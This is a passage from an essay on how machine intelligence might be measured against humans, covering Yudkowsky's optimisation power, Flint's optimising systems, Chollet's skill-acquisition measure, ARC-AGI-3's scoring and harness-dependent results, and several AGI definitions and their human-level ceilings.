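| The person's | 16 | $\log_2(1024/16) = 6$ bits |
| The machine's | 4 | $\log_2(1024/4) = 8$ bits |
| The best possible | 1 | $\log_2(1024/1) = 10$ bits |

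Doing better than a person on this task means scoring more than 6 bits. The maximum score is 10 bits, which depends on the number of possible layouts and not on human brains. With a million possible layouts, it would be about 20 bits. A person who found the best layout would tie with the best possible machine, but only on this task.

### Many domains and few resources

The definition includes "cross-domain" because a high score on one task isn't enough for intelligence. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job. A person who watches them can learn to do both, and might strengthen a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky groups Deep Blue with the bee and the beaver. If Kasparov had kicked the computer off the table during their match, Deep Blue could not have foreseen or prevented it.

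Yudkowsky doesn't require success in every possible universe, since most are too disordered for any agent to do well in. But unlike Legg and Hutter, he gives no rule for combining scores from different domains. Adding up the bits is not a good rule, because Deep Blue's total would rise with every game it won, though it wouldn't be getting more intelligent. The sum measures how small a target the agent has hit across all the tasks together. For example, an agent that scores 2 bits on one task and 3 on an unrelated one has hit a target of 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32 of the combined outcomes, which is 5 bits.

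The definition includes the word "efficient" mainly because of evolution. Natural selection produced both the bee and the beaver, and it can improve anything that affects reproduction, so it is a powerful optimiser in many domains. Judged only by results, it would beat any human engineer, since nobody can yet build a butterfly. Yudkowsky still calls it stupid by human standards, because it has to test each design on living things, while engineers can reject most bad designs without building them. He thinks engineers with 3.85 billion years and $10^{44}$ experiments would make things far better than anything in biology.

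Evolution is arguably more than blind trial and error, because it has produced ways to evolve faster, such as sexual reproduction, which can bring together useful mutations from different parents. But an organism still has to live or die to test each new combination.

Yudkowsky therefore suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources used. This would rank evolution below human engineers, since evolution has used vastly more time and material.

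### How finely to divide the outcomes

The scores in the warehouse example depend on what counts as a separate outcome. Suppose that each layout ranked 5th to 16th comes in five versions, which differ only in where the coffee machine goes, and that this makes a tiny difference to speed. If we list the versions separately, these 12 outcomes become 60, and the total rises from 1,024 to 1,072. The machine's layout is still 4th. If the person chose the slowest version of the old 16th layout, it is now 64th. The scores become

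$$\text{person: } \log_2 \frac{1072}{64} \approx 4.07 \qquad \text{machine: } \log_2 \frac{1072}{4} \approx 8.07$$

The gap has grown from 2 bits to 4, although both warehouses are exactly as they were.

Dividing up outcomes that are worse than both layouts would raise both scores equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. But it could still give a trivial achievement a high score. Suppose a machine is built to print the smallest whole number it can, starting from 0, and it prints 0. It scores about 33 bits if its printer has room for ten digits and about 66 if there is room for twenty, even though the problem is no harder with the bigger printer.

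Yudkowsky knew that counting works only when the outcomes are already separate, and said that otherwise we need a way to weight each part of the space of outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) suggests using the probability that each outcome would happen by default, for example if the agent did nothing. A score of 2 bits then means there was a 1 in 4 chance of an outcome at least this good by default. This fixes the warehouse example. If each original layout had a 1 in 1,024 chance, its five versions share that chance, so the person again scores 6 bits and the machine 8.

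But someone has to choose the default. A commenter on the same post points out that tacos are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so getting one in the desert should score higher. However, to set the probabilities correctly, we must already know how hard it is to get a taco in each place, which is close to what we wanted to measure.

It can also be hard to leave the agent out of the default. If a friend is driving you to the airport in a city you don't know, you expect to arrive even though you can't predict a single turn. To score your friend's driving, you might compare it with a car that turned at random at every junction. But to do that, you have to decide in advance which part of the situation is the agent and ignore what you know about it.

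The choice of default can even make people the standard again. Yudkowsky notes that solutions that seem obvious to us tend not to impress us, even if a chimpanzee would find them very hard. Suppose the default in the warehouse example is an average person's choice instead of a random one, and half of all people would choose a layout at least as good as the 16th best. Finding that layout would then score 1 bit instead of 6.

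Another problem is that a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and are worth 0, 3 and 4 to an agent. One plan guarantees the middle outcome. Another gives an even chance of the best or the worst, so it is worth 2 on average. The middle outcome scores $\log_2(3/2) \approx 0.58$ bits, but the gamble scores 0.79 bits on average, because the best outcome scores 1.58 and the worst 0. The measure therefore rates the gamble higher, although the first plan is worth more to the agent.

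For such cases, Yudkowsky proposes ranking plans by their expected value and asking how small a share of the possible plans is at least as good as the one chosen. This gives the right order here, but we have to decide what counts as a separate plan and put a number on how much the agent values each outcome. Numbering the outcomes from worst to best would be easy, but *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) calls this an "unjustified hack".

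*Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes another measure that takes account of how much the agent values each outcome. It calculates what share of the value expected by default comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, with value measured from the worst outcome. The score is flawed because it depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome can't happen. For example, if three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10, reaching the best scores 0.14 bits. Adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 raises the score for the same achievement to 1.58 bits.

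### Reading preferences from behaviour

Yudkowsky's measure uses the agent's own preferences, so it can give a high score to the agent that skilfully avoids reward, which Legg and Hutter's formula ranks last. But an observer has to work out what the agent prefers, and it is easy to find preferences where there are none. Any given sequence of 30 coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion, so an observer who assumed that a mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up would credit that mind with 30 bits of optimisation power.

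The economist Robin Hanson commented on *Optimization* that unless we limit the preferences we are willing to consider, we can explain any behaviour as optimising something, though he added that this doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied that we should credit a thing with preferences only when this helps us predict what it will do. Describing a coin as wanting a particular sequence takes at least as long as writing the sequence down, and doesn't help us predict the next 30 flips. By contrast, someone who knows that Deep Blue is trying to win can predict that it will beat them, even if they can't predict any of its moves.

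This is a sensible test, but whether something passes it depends partly on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict people as we predict the moving parts of a machine, without mentioning their goals. One critic objected that to someone who knew everything, nothing would be an optimiser. A defender answered that the score measures how surprising the result would be if there were no optimiser, and that knowing there is one doesn't change this. This answer defends the score once we have decided to treat something as an agent, but it gives no basis for that decision.

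Knowing the agent's preferences also doesn't tell us how ambitious they are. Someone who only wants to watch television at home can easily get their favourite outcome and score the maximum. A scientist who wants to cure a disease and gets halfway there may score less, even though the scientist would do much better if both wanted the cure. The bits measure how far each agent got up its own preference ranking, so they are a poor guide to which of two agents could do more unless both want roughly the same things.

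### Rocks, gases and trees

If we attribute preferences too freely, even a rock can get a high score. Suppose a boulder rolls to the lowest of 1,024 possible resting places in a valley. If we say it prefers low places, it scores the full 10 bits. Yudkowsky would say that we can already predict from gravity where the boulder will go, so attributing preferences to it adds nothing, just as we don't need to say that a two-headed coin wants to land heads.

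In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint treats the agent and its surroundings as one system. The system is optimising if it tends to move from a wide range of starting points to a much smaller set of end points, and still does so when something disturbs it on the way. A team of builders with a site and a blueprint is an example. If someone knocks down a wall, the builders rebuild it and still finish the house. A satellite is not an optimising system, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

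On this account the boulder optimises, but only weakly. If you push it partway up the side of the valley, it rolls back down unless a fence stops it. A robot with the goal of getting the boulder to the bottom can lift it over the fence, so a system that includes the robot can recover from more kinds of disturbance. Flint sees optimisation as increasing gradually from the boulder to the robot, with no sharp line between things that optimise and things that don't.

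A heated gas in a room is a harder case, because it seems to head for an evenly spread state from almost any starting point. But almost every arrangement of its molecules is evenly spread, so the target is hardly smaller than the range of starting points. Flint makes this argument about the whole universe, which is slowly turning into a uniform gas, and concludes that the universe is at most an extremely weak optimising system. Yudkowsky's formula gives much the same result. If 1,023 out of 1,024 arrangements are evenly spread and equally good, reaching one of them scores about 0.001 bits.

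The two approaches can classify a bottle cap differently. Daniel Filan, whose examples Flint discusses, pointed out that a cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, a small share of all the places they could be. The cap might therefore qualify as an optimiser under a simple count. Flint says it isn't one, because it can't bring back any water that gets out.

Filan also asks whether a person's liver optimises for making money, since the person couldn't make any without it. Flint replies that the question is a mistake, like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. We can say that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, but we can't always say which part does the optimising. This answer is reasonable for livers, but it helps less when comparing a person with a machine, because the comparison requires knowing how much of the result each is responsible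 for.

Flint's account also isn't a measure of intelligence, and he doesn't present it as one. He notes that a tree can grow back after someone cuts through its trunk, which no machine can match, but few people would call the tree more intelligent than a chess program for that reason. Flint also describes how easily a system can be given a new goal, which is closer to intelligence. A small change to a robot's memory can give it a new goal, which it will pursue just as reliably. Giving a tree a new goal, such as growing leaves of a different shape, would require changing the genes in all its cells. A measure of intelligence could count how many different goals a system could reach when redirected in this way, which would be another form of Yudkowsky's cross-domain requirement.

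There is still no agreed way to draw these distinctions. *Defining optimization*, a page by researchers trying to define an optimising system, acknowledges that no formal definition is generally accepted.

### Which resources to divide by

Even with a good way to measure results, we would need a way to measure the resources used. Tim Tyler, another commenter on *Optimization*, pointed out that if resources don't count, the best method is usually to try every possibility. One reply, in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), is that the measure already includes resources indirectly, since an AI that spends all its time calculating won't achieve much. This is true if the world keeps changing while the AI thinks, but in Legg and Hutter's environments nothing changes until the AI acts, so trying every possibility carries no penalty unless we count resources separately.

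Which agent is more efficient can depend on which resource we count. Suppose the person in the warehouse example takes an hour to find a layout, and the machine takes a minute. The person's brain uses about 20 watts and the machine uses 2,000.

| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power | 6 bits | 8 bits |
| Bits per hour | 6 | 480 |
| Energy used | 20 watt-hours | 33 watt-hours |
| Bits per watt-hour | 0.30 | 0.24 |

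The machine is 80 times as efficient with time but slightly less efficient with energy. We might also count the person's schooling, or the years engineers spent building the machine, as resources. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue's programmers had to write the program only once, though the program has to work out each game separately. Counting the programmers' work gives a very different answer from counting only the computing time in a match.

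A commenter on *Optimization* raised a related problem about people. The same man could build a better car today than in the early 1900s because of what others have discovered since, and he might not be able to build one alone on a desert island. Yudkowsky replied that this is one reason he speaks of optimisation "processes" and not just optimisers. He gave the example of a nuclear power plant, which takes a whole economy and a history of science to produce. Crediting the whole process describes the achievement well, but it makes it harder to say how intelligent any one engineer is.

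Dividing bits by resources is also a bad way to measure intelligence, even if we agree on how to count the resources. An agent that tries outcomes at random and keeps the best gets about one more bit each time it doubles the number of tries. To go from 10 bits to 20, it needs about a thousand times as many tries, so its bits per try fall by a factor of about 500. The measure therefore rates it as much less intelligent on the harder task, although it uses the same method. Division could also rank a phone that reasons like a young child above a supercomputer that reasons like an adult, if the phone uses little enough power. Legg and Hutter make much the same point with their example of the rat.

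Hanson objected that dividing by resources "makes little sense" and suggested using what economists call a production function, which describes how output depends on each input. A bakery's output, for instance, depends on its flour, ovens and workers, and an economist can estimate how many more loaves it would make with one more oven. For a mind, the inputs might include time, memory, computing power and knowledge. We could then ask how much each one adds when the others stay the same, instead of treating them as a single quantity called "resources".

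Yudkowsky answered that this is still a division, only now of extra output by extra input. He also doubted that economists' methods would work well for ideas. A second copy of an essay adds almost nothing to the first, so we can't measure output by counting essays as we would loaves of bread. Market prices would let us add up different inputs and outputs, but then we would be relying on the judgement of the people who set the prices. An intelligent agent may also find a way to skip some of the steps that an economist was measuring.

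But he accepted much of the criticism. If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion calculations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, both get the same number of bits per calculation, but he thought the second was probably better designed. He admitted that dividing by total resources was "handwaving" and said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one agent is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs can't be ranked.

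This weaker version is more convincing than the ratio. It still allows machines to be more intelligent than people, and it puts evolution below human engineers if Yudkowsky is right about what they could do with the same time and experiments. But if energy counts as a resource, it can't rank the person and the machine in the table, because the machine found a better layout but used more energy.

Hanson also asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth and power, since these help people achieve unlikely goals too. A foolish king may have more raw optimisation power than a brilliant peasant because he can command thousands of people. Comparing agents with equal resources helps, since the peasant might do better than the king with the same army and treasury. IQ tests similarly give everyone the same amount of time and don't allow calculators. But it isn't always clear what to make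 equal. Education, for example, can be seen as a resource, but it is also part of what makes a person able to think well.

Hanson also objected that "intelligence", in this broad sense, is little more than "betterness". We can say that one car is better than another, but we don't expect engineers to discover a single quantity of betterness and then increase it. If many different things help a mind succeed, calling their combined effect "intelligence" doesn't show that they have anything else in common. This is a fair warning against treating optimisation power as the cause of success, but it matters less if we only want to know whether a machine does better than people. A car's fuel economy is a useful number even though it depends on the engine, tyres and weight.

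### Whether the cost excludes a stored table

Counting resources excludes Block's table of conversations, provided that storage is one of them. Block estimates that about one grammatical sentence in $10^{15}$ makes sense, so a sensible reply represents about 50 bits of optimisation, and the 50 replies in an hour's conversation represent about 2,500. Even the smaller version of the table needs about $10^{750}$ entries, or about $2.5 \times 10^{-747}$ bits per entry. A person can hold the same conversation with fewer than $10^{11}$ neurons.

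If we count only the work done during the conversation, the table looks very efficient, since it just has to look up 50 replies. But it saves that effort only because someone did an enormous amount of work beforehand, and Yudkowsky's remark about Deep Blue suggests that we can count that work too. Spreading it over many conversations would make little difference, because nobody could ever have enough of them.

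Block held that the table has no intelligence because of how it produces its replies. Dividing by resources still leaves it with a tiny amount, and lowers its score only because the table is so large. A small table can score well per unit of resources. Noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, so a table of the best move in each would fit easily on a cheap chip and never lose. Only the requirement to succeed in many domains keeps such a chip from counting as highly intelligent.

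## Using people as the yardstick without requiring a brain like theirs

Legg and Hutter's formula and Yudkowsky's measure both leave some choices open, such as which environments count as simple and which resources to include. A middle position between these measures and the brain definition is to settle such choices by reference to people. Human abilities determine which tasks count or set a reference point on the scale, but a machine can do the tasks by any mechanism.

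James Watt based horsepower on how fast a working horse could turn a mill, but an engine doesn't have to work like a horse to have 300 horsepower. Similarly, a scale of intelligence based on people can extend beyond the human level. Some of these scales stop there because of how their designers score anything better.

### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can give a machine skill without making it intelligent. One way is to build in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did. Chollet thinks that only the engineers are then showing intelligence, and that their program is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof.

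The other way is to add training data. Chollet's simplest example is a program that stores a large number of situations with a good response to each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the response. With enough examples it could play any video game well, but it would fail in any situation unlike its examples. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

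Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and we can infer that they could learn much else. Chollet argues that this inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill in some other way.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. For a system that has to reach a set level of skill at each task, his formula is

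$$I = \operatorname{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

The average covers every task $T$ in some chosen range. $\theta_T$ is the skill level that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ reflects how much we value solving it. $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability of that course.

The fraction does most of the work. Its terms all refer to the shortest program that could do the task well enough:

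- $P$ (priors) is the share of that program that the system already contains before it starts learning.
- $E$ (experience) is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, relative to the length of the program. A slow learner that needs to see the same thing several times receives more.
- $GD$ (generalisation difficulty) is the share of the program that would still be missing if we had both the system's initial state and the simplest program that fits the training examples. It is high when the test differs a lot from the training.

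Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, and both have $GD = 0.5$ and $P = 0.1$. The first needs $E = 0.4$, so its fraction is $0.5/(0.1+0.4) = 1$. The second learns more slowly and needs $E = 0.9$, so its fraction is 0.5. A third program plays just as well because its engineers wrote the whole strategy into it. It has nothing left to learn, so $GD$ is 0 and so is the fraction. For the same reason, the chip that never loses at noughts and crosses has no intelligence on this measure, even at that game.

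This gives a good answer about the chip, but it has a strange consequence for a more capable machine. A machine that left the factory better than any specialist at medicine, law and engineering would have nothing to learn about them and would score close to zero. Chollet accepts this because he considers skill a product of intelligence, not intelligence itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue responding to Chollet, accepts that learning new skills efficiently shows intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. That seems right. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful for research, not that it is the one true definition.

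### Why Chollet keeps a human frame of reference

Legg and Hutter wanted one scale for every possible agent, but Chollet thinks a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary". He starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, under which any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. A method can only be good at some range of problems, so anyone measuring intelligence has to choose a range.

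He then argues that human intelligence is quite specialised, and compares it to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so tests of fitness would reveal a general factor, much as IQ tests do. But even the fittest person can't survive on the surface of Venus, and our minds have similar limits. People come close to the best answer when they look for the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They are also good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much less good in three, and almost unable to do it in four.

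Chollet concludes that we should measure AI on tasks that matter to people, because at present these are the only ones we can meaningfully assess. His argument shows that someone has to choose the tasks. It is less clear that the choice has to be a human one in any strong sense, since "tasks that matter to people" could mean tasks that people can do or tasks that people want done. Predicting protein shapes matters a great deal to us, but we are bad at it without computers, so a test limited to what people can do would miss this and any other ability we lack.

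Within the chosen range, though, Chollet's formula doesn't cap scores at the human level. If a person needed $P + E = 0.5$ to learn the card game and a machine needed half as much, with the same $GD$, the machine would score twice as high. Chollet sees no reason in advance to think that human efficiency is an upper bound, and says that a system with greater efficiency or a broader range would be more intelligent than we are.

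### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, because it depends on finding shortest programs. He has instead helped to design a series of tests, which the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the latest one, describes a collection of small video games without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

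The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. They assume only what Chollet thinks everyone knows more or less from birth, for instance that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

The score compares the number of actions a machine takes with the number a person takes. For each level, the human baseline $h$ is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the machine takes $a$ actions, its score for the level is

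$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

This is the official scorer's formula as it appears in *VISTA* (2026), a paper about one system for playing the games. If the baseline is 10 actions, the scores are:

| Machine's actions | $(h/a)^2$ | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 8 | 1.56 | 115% |
| 5 | 4.00 | 115% |

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A level the machine doesn't finish scores zero.

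Squaring the ratio lowers the scores of machines that try things at random until something works. But only actions in the game count, so a machine can think for as long as it likes between them without lowering its score. As in Legg and Hutter's environments, nothing in the game changes until the machine acts.

### The scores, and what they depend on

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember between moves. At the launch in March 2026, the foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent in the revised results the foundation published in April.

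The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official harness discarded the OpenAI model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI reported a much higher score when the model kept its reasoning and summarised older material. Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer are fair, but harnesses built for the benchmark are not. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* give the results for two later models.

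| Model | Date | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | Official, fixed prompt and no tools | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Official | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | OpenAI's own, in OpenAI's test | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Official | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

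With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 96.7 percent on the lowest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter, far more than on the highest setting with the Standard harness. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies. The Provider Adapter arguably gives a closer comparison with people, since a human player doesn't forget their train of thought after every move.

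In the Provider Adapter on its highest setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. By the test's own measure, then, it learned the games more efficiently than people do. But it cost much more. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817 for 55 games, about $340 each, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

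It is also unclear how much of this skill comes from training data. Counting actions captures a machine's experience in the game, but not what it learned beforehand, which Chollet's formula would count as priors. The games behind the official scores are private, so no model should have seen them, but a developer can still train a model on many similar ones. The foundation thinks this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' code for colours, such as 3 for green, although nobody had told it the code.

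The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the same doubt about ARC-AGI-3, whose format was public before Anthropic finished Opus 5. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used.

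### A ceiling in the scoring

ARC-AGI-3 allows any mechanism, so the ceiling argument about similarity to a brain doesn't apply to it. But its score is still capped at about the human level. A machine can score up to 115 percent on a level, but its score for a whole game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completes, which is at most 100 percent.

If one machine matches the human baseline on all five levels of a game and another needs half as many actions on every level, both score 100 percent for the game, even though the second gets 115 percent for each level. The extra 15 percent can only make up for weaker levels. A machine that took twice as many actions as people on level 2 and half as many on the other four would average $(13 \times 1.15 + 2 \times 0.25)/15 = 1.03$, so it would also get 100 percent.

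The designers had a sensible reason to cap the score on each level. If a machine found a trick that finished a 20-action level in 2 actions, the squared ratio would be 100, and that one level would outweigh all the others. But the cap leaves almost no room to improve on Astra's 99.9 percent, and we know that Astra beat the human baseline only because ARC Prize also published the number of actions. Without the caps, the ratio $h/a$ would work like horsepower and show how far a machine had gone past the human level. With them, the score shows only how close a machine has come to that level.

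This ceiling also depends on which human sets it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline at launch was the second-best of the ten people who tried each game, and no level could score more than 100 percent. By the April revision, the foundation was using the median player and allowing scores of up to 115 percent per level. The same machine could therefore fall short of "human level" in March and reach it in April. Choosing a standard human brain poses a more serious version of this problem.

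### Ten abilities, ten percent each

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues also take people as the standard, but look at many abilities instead of one kind of learning. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this precise, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on how people's scores on different tests correlate. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and these into narrower ones.

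Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the tests psychologists use on people to measure AI systems. A system can earn up to 10 percentage points for each of ten abilities, and a score of 100 percent means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
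| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories shows why a profile of abilities is more informative than a single success. The model could do the mathematics in the tests but couldn't reliably remember what it had learned from a user the week before. These scores date from October 2025 and don't cover later models such as Astra.

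*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, rates this one highly for breadth. The list of abilities comes from an existing theory, so developers can't drop the ones their system is bad at. The paper also finds the definition ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whether performing when prompted is enough.

The list might still be wrong for machines, because it comes from differences among people, and a machine's abilities may group together quite differently. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to test the underlying abilities that people have, not just tasks that a system could do by compensating for a weakness. A system with poor memory that kept excellent notes might therefore do the same job as a person and still lose points. This brings the score a little closer to the brain definition, though the score concerns mental functions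 rather than neurons.

The score has a stricter ceiling than ARC-AGI-3's. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so a successor that proved theorems beyond any mathematician would get no more. A well-educated person and the thousand-times-faster emulation of that person's brain would both score 100 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this, since they wanted a test of human-level AI and not of a "superhuman aggregate" of everyone's knowledge and skills. The score is useful for that purpose, but it can't rank the intelligence of two systems that have both reached 100 percent.

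It can also mislead before then. A system that couldn't hear would score 90 percent whether it equalled us at the other nine abilities or far surpassed us. A deaf adult would lose points for the same reason. The brain definition was worse in one respect, because improving beyond the human level lowered a machine's score, whereas here it leaves the score unchanged.

### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, assesses what systems can do rather than how they do it, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). The framework rates performance by comparison with people, including performance that surpasses ours, and separately distinguishes narrow systems from general ones.

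*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes the upper levels of the scale. A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th. Level 5, "Superhuman", requires outperforming all humans. The general systems of around 2024 had reached only the first level, "Emerging".

The levels can show that a machine is more capable than any person, as the puzzle about hyperintelligence requires, but not that one such machine is more capable than another. They are based on percentiles, which measure the share of people a system outperforms, and that share can't exceed 100%. Stockfish would be at Level 5 for chess both before and after it gained its neural network, although the new version would regularly beat the old one.

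*Defining AI Agents* also reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the framework treats generality as all or nothing. They propose five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the levels with a list of human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. It argues that earlier tests, including those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare systems with people reliably enough. Both proposals should make it easier to tell whether a machine has reached the human range, but a longer list of human abilities or a better sample of people wouldn't by itself help compare machines that have gone past it.

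### Wang's principle and two replies

Wang instead bases his own definition on a principle he abstracts from human intelligence, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", and any system that follows it qualifies. People rarely know everything relevant to a decision or have time to think it all through, so they learn from experience and make do. A machine that handled its limits in this way would count as intelligent even if it had no neurons. AIXI would not, because it needs unlimited computation.

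Wang's definition works fairly well for classifying systems, but it doesn't rank them, and Wang sees no level of intelligence beyond following the right principles. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang by researchers at Cambridge, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role. They argue that this would better fit how people talk about animals and human experts. For example, we call one crow cleverer than another because it solves more puzzles, even though both adapt. The change would also allow for machines above the human level. If two systems both adapt with limited knowledge and resources, the one that succeeds at more tasks could count as more intelligent, even if the other is a person.

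In another reply, *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, the computer scientist Peter Stone (2020) accepts Wang's definition as one of many that researchers might use. But he thinks it falls short on exactness, one of Carnap's criteria, because nobody could understand it without the two and a half pages of explanation that follow it. He prefers a broad definition from a 2016 report, under which AI technologies are inspired by how people use their nervous systems and bodies but typically work quite differently.

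Stone also thinks Wang's description of capability definitions should leave room for superhuman performance. Wang's formula requires a computer to give an answer similar to a person's, $a_i^C \approx a_j^H$. Read literally, this would penalize a chess program for a move much better than any a grandmaster would find. Replacing "similar to" with "at least as good as" would fix this, but we would then need a standard for judging which answers are better that doesn't come from what people do.

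## Whether intelligence can be placed on one scale

Even if we had a standard for judging answers to every kind of problem, we would still have to combine the results into a single measure. A machine might prove theorems that no mathematician can prove but be unable to remember the next day who asked for them. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that "more intelligent than a person" has no clear meaning under any definition, because the phrase assumes a single scale that covers both people and machines. If they are right, the brain definition's trouble with hyperintelligence is not a reason to prefer another definition, since the others have the same trouble.

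### No neutral way to add up abilities

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the assumption that intelligence can be placed on one scale the linear model of intelligence. The model puts narrow AI below people, AGI roughly level with them and superintelligence above. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on it too, because intelligence can't grow exponentially unless intelligences can be ordered from lower to higher.

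They first object to using the human level as a point on the scale because they consider it a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people revise it when machines reach it, as they did with chess. This complaint is less serious than the other two, because people may have learned from Deep Blue that a machine can play chess well without broad ability.

The vagueness is harder to remove. Suppose someone lists every type of mental task, weights each one, tests a system on all of them and combines the results into a single score, such as 3.56, perhaps with a penalty for doing very badly at anything important. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that there will always be another scoring model, about as plausible, that gives a very different result.

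One objection to using humans as the standard is that it is unprincipled, because it favours whatever our species happens to be good at. Apes presumably have general intelligence although they can't spell, so it is unclear why the standard should be humans rather than apes. People learn language easily but find it hard to reason about abstract propositions, and a species with the opposite strengths would probably design a different scale.

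They admit that science could solve part of the problem by finding a real quantity that underlies performance in many domains, but they doubt that one exists. Making out the shapes of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, yet it isn't clear that this belongs to the same ability as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out of general intelligence would exclude a large part of human cognition and of what AI researchers have worked on.

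Their own definition, the capacity to use information to achieve goals, doesn't supply the weights either. Like Chollet, they stress that people succeed only in a narrow range of environments. Calling a language model stupid because its server was left in a desert without power would be as unfair as calling people stupid because they echolocate poorly. Legg and Hutter's weighting by simplicity depends on the choice of reference machine, so it is less neutral than it looks.

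### Likeness to us as a separate question

We can still compare machines with people in other ways, such as by asking how much a system thinks like us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar if it is similar to ours and strange if it is not. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than that of an octopus, whose mind evolved in a very different environment. But an octopus has to find food and a mate, so it has more in common with us than an AI system does. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider AI the strangest intelligence people have met so far.

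If intelligence means functioning like a human brain, nothing can be more intelligent than we are. Familiarity has the same limit, because nothing can be more familiar to us than ourselves. That limit is harmless because familiarity is only resemblance to us, and an unfamiliar intelligence might still achieve far more than we can. Someone who likes the brain definition because it picks out a real difference between minds can keep that difference and call it familiarity.

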